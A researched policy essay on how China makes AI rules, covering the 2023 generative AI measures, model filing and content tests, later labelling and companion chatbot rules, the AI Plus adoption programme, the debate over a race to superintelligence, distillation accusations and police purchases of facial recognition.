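A Chinese AI rule usually starts with a change in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Xi's statements and party ideology shape how officials understand the problem. Scholars, journalists and companies argue about solutions, and ministries turn some of their ideas into requirements. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, calls this a "policy funnel," though ideas often move back and forth between the stages. Xi himself decided to cancel the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group in 2020, but Sheehan found no sign that Xi had worked on the details of the AI rules.

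Most of the drafting happens in private. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan reconstructed the usual steps, partly by talking to people who had advised on earlier rules.

1. A bureau of the CAC writes a draft with help from outside lawyers and engineers. It may consult more than 100 experts, and some of them write parts of the text.
2. Other CAC bureaus comment on the draft, followed by other ministries.
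3. The CAC publishes the draft and invites comments from the public.
4. Officials revise it and send it around the ministries again.
5. The CAC publishes the final text, often with other ministries as co-signatories.

Ministries that sign a rule can add their own demands. When China's competition regulator signed a 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, the final text gained a ban on using algorithms to create monopolies. Companies try to influence the discussion earlier in the process. In 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed the neutral term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes," and the CAC adopted it. This may have backfired, because Tencent's definition included harmless uses of AI-generated media, and the resulting rule covered those too.

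That rule took ten months to get from draft to final text. The CAC finished the generative AI rules in three.

### The April draft and the July text

The comparison below uses Huang, Toner and colleagues' translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and AGORA's text of the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

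| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of outputs | Outputs must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take "effective measures" to make outputs more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
| Internal research | Rules cover "research, development, and use" of generative AI products | Rules exempt research, development and use that does not serve the mainland public |
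| Filing with the CAC | Every product offered to the public | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited outputs | Providers must prevent repeats within three months, for example by retraining the model | Providers must correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings and orders to correct; in serious cases, suspension or termination plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and orders to correct; in serious cases, suspension |

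The changes on accuracy mattered most. Language models sometimes produce false statements, and nobody knows how to prevent this completely. Under the draft, a company would have broken the rules whenever its chatbot got a date wrong, while the final text requires it to make a reasonable effort to be accurate. The same change let companies train models on text from millions of websites, which no company could check for truth and objectivity.

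The July text's exemption for internal research may have been a smaller change than the English translation of the draft suggests. In Chinese, the draft's article on scope can also mean that the rules apply only to people who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. On that reading, the draft never covered a laboratory's private experiments. The exemption still helped companies and universities that feared a hostile interpretation, because it removed the ambiguity.

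The fine in the draft was at most about $14,000. Dropping it made little difference to a company like Baidu, because the final text still refers to other laws with much larger penalties. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue. Regulators also kept the power to suspend a service, which would hurt a chatbot company far more than that fine.

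The party gave up very little control over speech. Both versions require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that promotes separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system. The July text dropped a vague ban on anything that might upset the economic or social order, but added a ban on content that harms the nation's image. It also required the CAC to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

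### Who wanted looser rules

Chinese scholars held roundtables on the draft and published articles suggesting specific changes. Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group of users a month before the draft appeared, lobbied more quietly, according to a paper by Scott Singer and Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Han Kun Law Offices (2023), a Chinese firm, published suggestions on the problems companies would face in complying.

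They had good timing, because growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The leadership was already worried about ChatGPT, and it seemed that American chip controls might keep Chinese companies behind. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who took part in the debate, gave her analysis of the final rules a title that translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

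Her phrase resembles the China argument in American politics, with the countries reversed. In both countries, rivalry gave people who wanted lighter rules a national security argument for them. In China, that argument helped them remove requirements that engineers could not meet, but the political content rules stayed. Sheehan notes that few participants in these debates challenge party ideology or Xi's stated wishes, so the debate is not a reliable guide to what Chinese scholars would have liked to change.

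The NDRC also gained from the looser text. It was the second of seven agencies to sign, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures partly indicates a ministry's influence, which affects budgets and careers. The Ministry of Science and Technology got the rules to cite a law it oversees, on scientific progress, as part of their legal basis.

### How a model gets approved

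A filing in China is normally a simple record. The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, for example, allowed companies to file within ten business days after launching a service. Generative AI companies submit much more information, including details of their training data and an assessment of their own security, and officials do not accept the filing until they think the model is safe enough. The filing system has therefore become close to a licensing system, although the Interim Measures do not call it one.

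At first companies and officials negotiated over what was safe enough. In October 2023 a standards body proposed numerical tests. Under the draft, according to the Carnegie Endowment, each set of training data had to contain less than 4% objectionable material, and over 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The version adopted in 2024 raised the limit for training data to 5%. It also required at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion and discrimination to the theft of trade secrets.

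The 2024 version also tests when a model refuses to answer. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid every mention of China.

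A model that barely passes can give an unacceptable answer to one sensitive question in ten. The party may tolerate this because a chatbot answers one person at a time. Singer and Sheehan point out that a bad answer about Tiananmen threatens party control less than a post that millions of people share.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes the filing results every two months, most recently for September and October in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A total of 988 generative AI services had completed filing by June 30 (TMTPost, *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026), and another 124 did so in July and August (Yicai, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026). National filings cover new models and models that a company has modified. An app that simply connects to a model already on file needs only a local registration.

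| Total by | National filings | Local registrations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | | Carnegie Endowment |
| End of 2024 | 302 | | Carnegie Endowment |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 | TMTPost |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The CAC accepted about 20 services a month in 2024 and over 60 a month in the autumn of 2026. It does not publish how many companies it turned away or how many gave up, so these figures do not give a pass rate. Zilan Qian explains in *China's AI Landscape* that the filings track model families rather than individual models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry, and that few developers file again when they update a model. Officials may therefore test a company's first chatbot carefully and never formally test a much more capable successor.

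### The rules of 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible to users, while others are metadata inside the file. The CAC and three other agencies adopted the rules in March 2025. The rules mainly help the party control information, because hidden labels make it easier to trace fakes to their source. They also protect people from fraud, and the European Union's AI Act requires labelling for similar reasons.

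China still has no general AI law. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing one, and Sheehan expected a draft in 2023 or 2024. As Chinese leaders turned to growth, they put the law off and continued with narrower rules. The delay helps growth because companies know the existing rules, and a general law could impose new duties on all of them at once. In October 2025, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding a short article that supports AI research and calls for better monitoring of AI's risks.

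The second AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, is the clearest sign of concern about catastrophic risks. A cybersecurity standards committee and China's national computer emergency centre wrote it under the CAC's guidance. It discusses loss of control, the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the spread of flaws through open-weight models. Its main purpose is safety, and it follows Xi's warning to the Politburo that April about "unprecedented" risks. But the framework is only guidance, so developers face no penalty for ignoring it. The mandatory content tests do not measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

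The rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. According to a University of Cologne blog, they treat emotional dependence on AI as a separate risk, after reports that some users had relationships with chatbots for months or years. A draft from December 2025 would have made companies remind users to take a break after two hours and have a person take over a conversation if the user talked about suicide. The final rules are fairly narrow and cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction.

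The rules mainly serve social stability and the protection of children, but they also burden companies. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents. Only one of the 133 services that the CAC accepted in September and October was a human-like interaction service. Companies may be avoiding the category, or few of their products may fall within it.

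In two recent cases, Chinese arbitrators and judges rejected a company's switch to AI as legal grounds for dismissing a worker. Beijing's labour authorities publicised the first case in December 2025. A company had switched to AI and dismissed a man who collected map data. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if circumstances have changed so much that nobody can carry it out, but the arbitrators decided that this did not apply because the company itself had chosen to adopt AI. In 2026 a Hangzhou court reached a similar conclusion about an employee who checked the answers of AI models. His employer had offered him another job at 40% less pay and fired him when he refused.

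Companies can still automate work under these decisions. An employer can retrain people, offer them a reasonable transfer or agree on severance pay. An unlawful dismissal costs twice the normal severance, so the rulings mostly make it more expensive to replace people quickly. The rulings don't bind other Chinese courts the way precedents do in the United States, though judges pay attention to cases that higher authorities publicise.

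### Public opinion without elections

Chinese people appear to be much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people may be careful about criticising a technology that the government promotes. The survey also doesn't reflect any effect of AI on jobs since 2024.

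China had over 700 million generative AI users by June 2026, up from 602 million six months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). That is about half the population, but many people use a technology they distrust. Americans also use AI heavily while telling pollsters it will do more harm than good.

Because China has no competitive elections, public anger about a specific abuse probably affects regulation more than general attitudes do. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to run red lights, and the article spread widely. A year later the CAC's rule on recommendation algorithms required companies to protect workers whose hours and pay depend on algorithms. Advisers on the rule told Sheehan that the article was the reason for this requirement. The CAC is unusually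 sensitive to such outcries because it monitors and censors online discussion.

Police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes, and they arrested a prominent organiser in early 2021. Chinese people can therefore get protection from companies if enough of them are angry, but they can't safely organise to demand it. The same rules offer them no comparable protection from the government's use of AI.

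### Open argument or signals from above

Sheehan's work suggests that Chinese AI rules come out of bargaining among ministries and arguments by scholars, journalists and companies. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Angela Zhang (2024), gives the leadership a larger role. In her account, officials and judges watch closely for signs of what their superiors want. They look to a new rule to learn whether to be harsh or lenient, even when its wording is too vague to enforce.

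Her main example is the crackdown on technology companies. In November 2020 regulators published draft rules for online lending, stopped Ant's listing the next day, and released draft competition guidelines about a week later. Officials in other fields took this as a signal to act against large companies too. Over the next two years the crackdown wiped more than $1 trillion off the companies' market value. By 2023 the leadership wanted to restore business confidence, and the softened AI rules were a signal to officials to be lenient.

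The two accounts overlap a good deal. Angela Zhang agrees that ministries bargain and companies lobby. In their 2025 paper, Sheehan and Singer describe a cycle much like hers, in which the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and relaxes it when it feels weak. Both accounts explain 2023 well, because the leadership wanted growth and the scholars told it which clauses would hinder that growth.

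The later rules are a better test of whether officials mainly follow one signal from above. If they do, rules on different subjects should become stricter or looser at about the same time, but in 2025 and 2026 they did not. The CAC added duties on labelling and companion chatbots while it accepted new models faster than ever, and the general law remained shelved. This fits Sheehan's earlier account better, since each rule dealt with a particular problem and had its own supporters. The companion chatbot rules also went through a public draft.

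Angela Zhang could reply that the signal has not changed since 2023. None of the new rules threatens the main business of Alibaba or DeepSeek, and nothing resembles the 2020 campaign. She also wrote that the party would have little reason to regulate AI strictly until its harms threatened stability, and that job losses had not yet done so. The labour rulings may mean that job losses are getting closer to that point. Her account explains the rulings better than Sheehan's does, because Chinese courts are supposed to follow central policy and no long public debate preceded the rulings.

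Singer and Sheehan saw that the cycle would be hard to apply after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, when Chinese AI looked strong but the economy was weak. Confidence should have led the party to tighten control, and economic worries to loosen it. So far, the party has tightened control in a few areas where this does little economic harm. Angela Zhang's account is probably the best guide to how harshly officials will act, and Sheehan's to what the next rule will contain.

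Whether open argument or leadership priorities drive Chinese policy matters most for dangerous capabilities. Chinese scientists who warn about loss of control could persuade ministries to add tests for it before anything goes wrong, provided that open argument shapes policy. If leadership priorities do, officials may stay lenient until an accident frightens their superiors. Angela Zhang fears that officials will wait for an accident, and the voluntary status of the 2025 framework is some evidence for her view.

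### Testing before release in two countries

The nearest American equivalent to the Chinese tests is in state laws on frontier models, such as California's SB 53. Both countries expect a company to examine its model before release and tell the government something about the results. Singer explains in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* that these duties are quite different in content. California's law requires companies to plan for an AI system that escapes human control or causes many deaths, while China's rules focus on information control and data protection.

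They also differ in who decides whether a model can be released. A Californian developer can release a model without permission once it has published the required documents, while a Chinese developer has to wait for the CAC's approval. American officials have also kept models off the market, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, but they did so case by case and without published criteria. In that respect China's system is more predictable, at least for a company willing to censor its model.

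The Chinese duty also starts later, when a developer offers a service to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research without filing anything, while SB 53 covers some risks from the internal use of models. An AI system that helps its developers build a stronger one could be dangerous long before its public release, and China's filing system would not detect that danger.

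Regulators may also borrow tools from a different political system. While the CAC was planning its algorithm registry, one of its advisers pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms that city agencies use, which lets citizens check on their government. China's registry is mostly a way for the government to check on companies.

An elected Chinese government would probably have dropped the political tests, which exist to protect the party's hold on power. A different Communist leader would probably have kept them, since the State Council's rules on internet content date from 2000, 12 years before Xi took over. The other measures depend less on the type of regime. California has its own law on companion chatbots, and many European democracies protect workers from dismissal at least as strongly as China does. In the United States, where most employers can fire people without giving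 a reason, the man in Hangzhou would probably have lost his case.

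## China's AI Plus programme and the question of what China is racing for

China's main AI policy sets deadlines for getting AI into factories, schools, hospitals and government offices, but none for building the most powerful model. American politicians and executives often say the two countries are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. If China's leaders mainly want to spread existing AI through their economy, the two countries may be pursuing different goals, and the claim that any American restriction would let China win is weaker.

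### The AI Plus opinions

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on AI Plus, which cover six fields, to every province and ministry (State Council 2025). These "opinions" are policy instructions that officials must carry out, but they create no penalties for companies.

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | AI models and shared datasets for research |
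| Industry | AI in product design, factories, farming and services |
| Consumption | AI phones, cars, home robots and companionship apps |
| People's livelihoods | AI tutors and health assistants; AI in jobs with labour shortages |
| Governance | AI in city management, public security and control of the internet |
| Global cooperation | Open-source AI and help for developing countries |

The main target is for "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Agents are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The State Council did not define the rate, which could be a share of people, households or companies. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and watches. People replace their phones every few years, and most new ones now have AI features, so China could get close to 70% without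 any factory changing how it works.

The plan for manufacturing is more specific. In MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), eight central bodies set goals for 2027 that include 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 applications for other companies to copy. They also want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models. Officials can count all of these, but counting agents won't show how many are useful.

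In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030 and has a section on AI Plus. The economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments. Tech Jacks Solutions' *China's 15th Five-Year Plan Embeds AI Across Its Entire Economy*, citing Reuters, reports a target for the core digital industries to reach 12.5% of GDP by 2030. Their share had just passed 10.5% by the end of the previous plan, according to the translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. A rise of two percentage points in five years is ambitious, but it does not suggest that the planners expect AI to transform the economy by 2030.

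### Who pays and how officials are judged

The State Council gave AI Plus no budget. It asked for more government funding, "patient capital" and public procurement, and left others, including banks, to find most of the money. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that some large banks were aiming for about 30% growth in lending to innovative companies. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (about $500 billion) by the end of 2025, though much of that had nothing to do with AI.

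The manufacturing plan also encourages local governments to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers," which reduce the cost of renting processing power and using AI models. Some local governments have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The finance ministry has proposed treating Chinese products as 20% cheaper when public bodies compare bids. Because the support comes from so many sources, nobody outside the government can give a reliable total for what AI Plus costs.

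The opinions set no quotas for provinces and direct officials to consider local conditions. But officials who want promotion have reason to beat a national target. Chongqing's action plan of December 2025 set a target penetration rate above 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national deadline, and above 80% by 2027. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) then set a 2030 target of more than 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industry. A table in the document compares each indicator's 2025 level with its target, which will make it easy for superiors to check the results.

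This kind of competition has already wasted money. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without considering demand or whether the grid could supply them. Xi complained about the same habit in July 2025, when he asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Central leaders are now trying to limit the overbuilding that their own targets encourage. The five-year plan calls for "orderly" construction and a national network that sends computing work to underused centres.

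There is little evidence yet of what AI Plus has achieved. The number of generative AI users is a poor measure, because a student who asks a chatbot for help with homework counts as much as an engineer who uses one to redesign a production line. Angela Zhang told DigiChina that robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, while only six American cities have commercial services. According to Chan, the robot maker Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But both industries were growing before AI Plus began, so these figures don't show how much the programme contributed.

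China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Companies usually get access to powerful AI through the cloud, so China's low rate could slow adoption for years. Researchers could test whether AI Plus itself works by comparing the productivity of companies that received vouchers with that of similar companies that did not.

### Slow growth, ageing, price wars and youth unemployment

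The five-year plan is unusually frank about the economy. It describes demand as sluggish, the mismatch between strong supply and weak demand as "acute," and the pressure on jobs and incomes as considerable. It also lists risks from property, local government debt and small banks. Property used to drive much of China's growth, and the leadership hopes AI and other new industries can replace it.

AI Plus fits the problem of ageing best. At the end of 2024, 22% of China's people were 60 or older, and the working-age population was shrinking. Robots and AI could do jobs that employers can't fill, and the State Council mentions labour shortages, dangerous jobs and care for the elderly.

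The programme could make youth unemployment worse. In August 2025 the unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached 18.9%. Many of these unemployed people are graduates who want the office jobs that language models do most easily. The State Council saw the danger and asked officials to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs and to use AI to assess risks to employment, but these instructions are much vaguer than the targets for adoption.

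AI Plus could also worsen China's price wars. Chinese companies in industries such as electric cars and solar panels have cut prices until few of them make a profit, and factory prices fell year on year in every month from October 2022 to the end of 2025. If AI helps these companies produce more while people buy no more than before, prices will fall further. The consumption part of AI Plus is meant to give people new things to buy, but some of these products are politically awkward. The State Council encouraged companionship apps in August 2025, and less than a year later the CAC's rules on human-like AI made them harder to offer.

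### Why Beijing favours adoption

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in the podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Chan thinks Chinese officials take AI very seriously, but see it as a technology like the computer or the internet, which becomes more valuable as more people use it.

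This view suits officials' careers. A mayor can show a visiting superior an automated factory before the 2027 deadline, whereas a bet on superintelligence might yield no results for a decade, or yield them in another city. It also suits China's industrial strengths. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector and makes most of the parts a robot needs, so its companies can put robots to work, collect data from them and use the data to build better ones.

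A single push for superintelligence would make China compete where it is weakest. Chan said in June that estimates of American spending on data centres and computing for the following year had reached at least a trillion dollars. Chinese laboratories have less capital and fewer good chips. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, according to Chan's testimony to Congress, but each chip will probably remain far behind Nvidia's best.

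It is hard to tell how much of this strategy is choice and how much is necessity. A government that can't win on computing power has good reason to say the race is about something else. Chan attributes the strategy both to a shortage of chips and capital and to the government's own priorities, but does not try to say which matters more.

### Whether there is a race to superintelligence

In the 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race to superintelligence is largely an American story. American companies, analysts and officials promoted it, and he sees little evidence that China's leaders were running such a race. He fears that the story could come true if each side acts on it.

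His argument is mainly about China's intentions, not about what AI could do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him accepting that AI might at some point let the leading country turn its lead into a lasting global advantage. Someone could therefore agree with him that China is not racing and still want the United States to reach that point first.

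Chan's testimony to a House committee in April 2026 supports part of this argument. He said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and that China is running "several different AI races," in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. He added that if only computing power and AGI mattered, the United States would have the decisive advantage. But he still describes the two governments as competing hard, and he wants the United States to keep its lead in frontier models.

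R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, disagrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh about who believes in the race. He told Brookings that American politicians use race talk more to justify policies they have already chosen, while in China the race is more "baked into the dynamic." The language of the five-year plan, which refers to winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition," fits his view. Chorzempa also sees striking similarities with Trump's AI Action Plan, because both governments want to speed up the development and adoption of AI. The rivalry is therefore real on both sides, but Americans may have invented the idea that both countries are racing toward the same goal.

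The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view comes from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was now the company's primary objective, and that September he called superintelligence the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said for years that he wants to build AGI. But companies also make such statements to attract investors and researchers. Alibaba's large AI budget doesn't prove that its statements are sincere, since a company may build data centres only to sell cloud services.

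Government documents give some support to both sides. The five-year plan calls for "exploring pathways towards general AI," and Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, pointed out to DigiChina that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI," and that the government's 2026 work report did not use the term. She concludes that officials regard AGI as worth researching but not urgent.

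The evidence of official interest is slightly stronger than she suggests. The Politburo had already told officials in April 2023 to attach importance to general AI. The five-year plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its major science projects, along with deep-sea stations and missions to the edge of the solar system. China makes research bets like this in many fields, and this one looks nothing like a crash programme.

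State computing projects are similarly ambiguous. The plan calls for feasibility studies on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which could train a model that rivals America's best. But the same chapter is about cheaper computing for small businesses, and a large cluster can serve thousands of them.

Another objection is that China would join the race once AGI looked achievable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that China would be a formidable competitor "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI." Recent history gives him some support, because Chinese leaders have reacted quickly to events. They reconsidered their approach to AI after ChatGPT's release, and they sped up an enormous effort to make their own chips in response to American controls.

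Waiting is sensible if a late starter can still catch up, and China has so far stayed only months behind. It would be a serious mistake if AI systems began to do most AI research and the leader's advantage grew every month. Beijing's present policy makes most sense if its leaders doubt this will happen soon, or expect enough warning to react. Aschenbrenner's prediction can therefore be true even if Chan describes current policy correctly.

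### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Speeches and slogans are weak evidence of what China is racing for, because all sides would expect Chinese officials to praise both adoption and frontier research. Decisions that require Beijing to give up something it values would be more informative.

| Decision to watch | If adoption is the aim | If China is already racing | If China would join later |
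|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the best chips | Many companies and regions | One or two leading laboratories | Many now, a few after a shock |
| Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong | Officials keep limiting them | Officials admit them quickly | Officials admit them after a shock |
| The strongest Chinese models | Companies keep publishing them | The state keeps them secret | Companies publish until one takes the lead |
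| An American breakthrough in automated AI research | More money for adoption | No sharp change, since the push has begun | A sudden national programme |

Most of the visible evidence so far fits a China that is pursuing adoption or will enter the race later. Beijing has refused most H200 chips, though this is weaker evidence because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. Public subsidies are spread across provinces and industries, and the leading laboratories compete with one another for chips and staff.

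There are also a few signs that the Chinese government sees AI as more than an ordinary industrial technology. American media reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. But these measures might only be meant to prevent the loss of staff and trade secrets.

A secret project is difficult to rule out, but it would need tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of China's best-known researchers, who would stop publishing. Outsiders could probably detect some of this. A change of mind among a few leaders would be hard to detect, so the absence of racing today is weak evidence of what China would do in two years.

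### Why Chinese companies publish their models

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba published the weights of over 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 series in 2024 alone, and that Z.ai and Moonshot later moved from mixed strategies towards more open ones. A government that expected AI to bring a decisive advantage would probably not let its companies give their best models away.

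Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models. A foreign bank may not want to send its data to a Chinese company, but it can run a downloaded model on its own computers. Publishing also lets a company with few chips reach users it could not serve itself, because those users supply their own processing power. Alibaba can give away a model and earn money from the cloud services that customers use to run it. An unknown laboratory can become well known by publishing a model, as DeepSeek did with R1.

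Low prices have brought these models many users. Edelman said some American companies feel uneasy about Chinese open models but use them anyway, because they cost about 5% as much as American ones. Airbnb's chief executive said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. But downloads don't bring in much money, and American companies still earn far more from their models.

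The government supports open-source AI development. The AI Plus opinions encourage universities to give students course credit for open-source work and to count it when assessing staff. At the World AI Conference in 2026, Xi called on China and other countries to encourage open-source development. Officials hope that open models will reduce China's dependence on foreign technology and let Chinese developers influence international standards.

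American export controls may have strengthened these incentives. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers "forked" software projects related to language models, or copied them to modify. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among projects associated with China, or one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The Chinese increase was largest around controls on advanced chips. Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power after the controls of 2022.

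This does not prove that the controls caused the change. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and interest in language models rose everywhere. American developers are a useful comparison, but Chinese developers may have reacted more strongly to ChatGPT because OpenAI did not offer it in China. Both governments also supported open-source AI before the controls became strict, according to the study.

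Open weights are weaker evidence against a race than they first appear. A company that is months behind gives away little by publishing its weights, since its American competitors already have better models. A better test is whether a Chinese company would publish the weights of the world's best model if it built one. The five-year plan doesn't stop Alibaba or other companies from keeping such a model closed, and Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed.

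### What the distillation accusations show

American companies say that Chinese laboratories stay close behind them partly through distillation. To copy a skill this way, a laboratory sends a stronger model many questions that require the skill, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. American developers also use distillation, usually to make smaller versions of their own models, but they object when a competitor uses their models this way without permission.

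In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns, in which networks of accounts hid who was behind them. The American companies have started sharing information to stop these campaigns.

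Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies, but it did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to check. Chan says Chinese programmers like Claude for their ordinary work, so heavy use from China does not prove distillation. But ordinary work would not easily explain thousands of coordinated accounts sending similar requests. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports stricter chip controls.

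Even if the accusations are all accurate, they show only that the laboratories tried to copy Claude's abilities, not how much they gained. To measure the gain, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers. DeepSeek's researchers said in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages they trained it on contained some text written by AI. That statement does not address Anthropic's later accusation.

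Chan thinks that distillation should be stopped, but that it does not fully explain China's progress. He points to original Chinese work, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the processing power and memory a model needs. Z.ai then adopted that method, and Moonshot has developed another for handling very long texts efficiently.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, probably helps a laboratory catch up more than it helps it take the lead. To get ahead, a laboratory needs its own research and a lot of computing power. If Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they need American models to keep improving. But the argument that the United States can't slow down because of China usually assumes that Chinese laboratories would continue at full speed.

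### How police contracts shaped Chinese AI

The government influences what companies build through its purchases, and public security is one of the AI Plus fields. The clearest evidence comes from facial recognition. In "AI-tocracy," published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman asked whether Chinese officials bought the technology to control protest, and how the purchases affected the companies that sold it.

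"AI-tocracy" combines records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. It compares the same places over time and finds that local police bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. Richer or larger cities might have both more protests and more cameras, but this method removes most of that difference.

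The economists used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the weather doesn't depend on what the police do. Still, places that bought facial recognition may also have tightened control in other ways.

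The contracts also helped the companies. In the two years after winning a police contract, a company produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for commercial customers. Companies also became more likely to export. The economists found no sign that these gains came at the expense of competitors without contracts. One likely reason for the gains is that police gave contractors access to huge collections of faces on video, which the companies could use to improve their other products.

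The study counts software products but doesn't measure their quality. Police may also have chosen companies that were about to grow anyway. The economists checked for differences before the contracts, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. News reports also miss many Chinese protests.

Later work by the same economists found the pattern abroad. They counted 201 export deals for facial recognition from China and 128 from the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, especially in years when they faced unrest. Political demand that began with Chinese police had therefore helped to create an export industry.

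A company does not need police data to train a language model, and politics affects these models more through censorship. In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3%. This is good evidence that the regime changes what a model will say, but not that it makes the model more capable, as police contracts apparently did for facial recognition.

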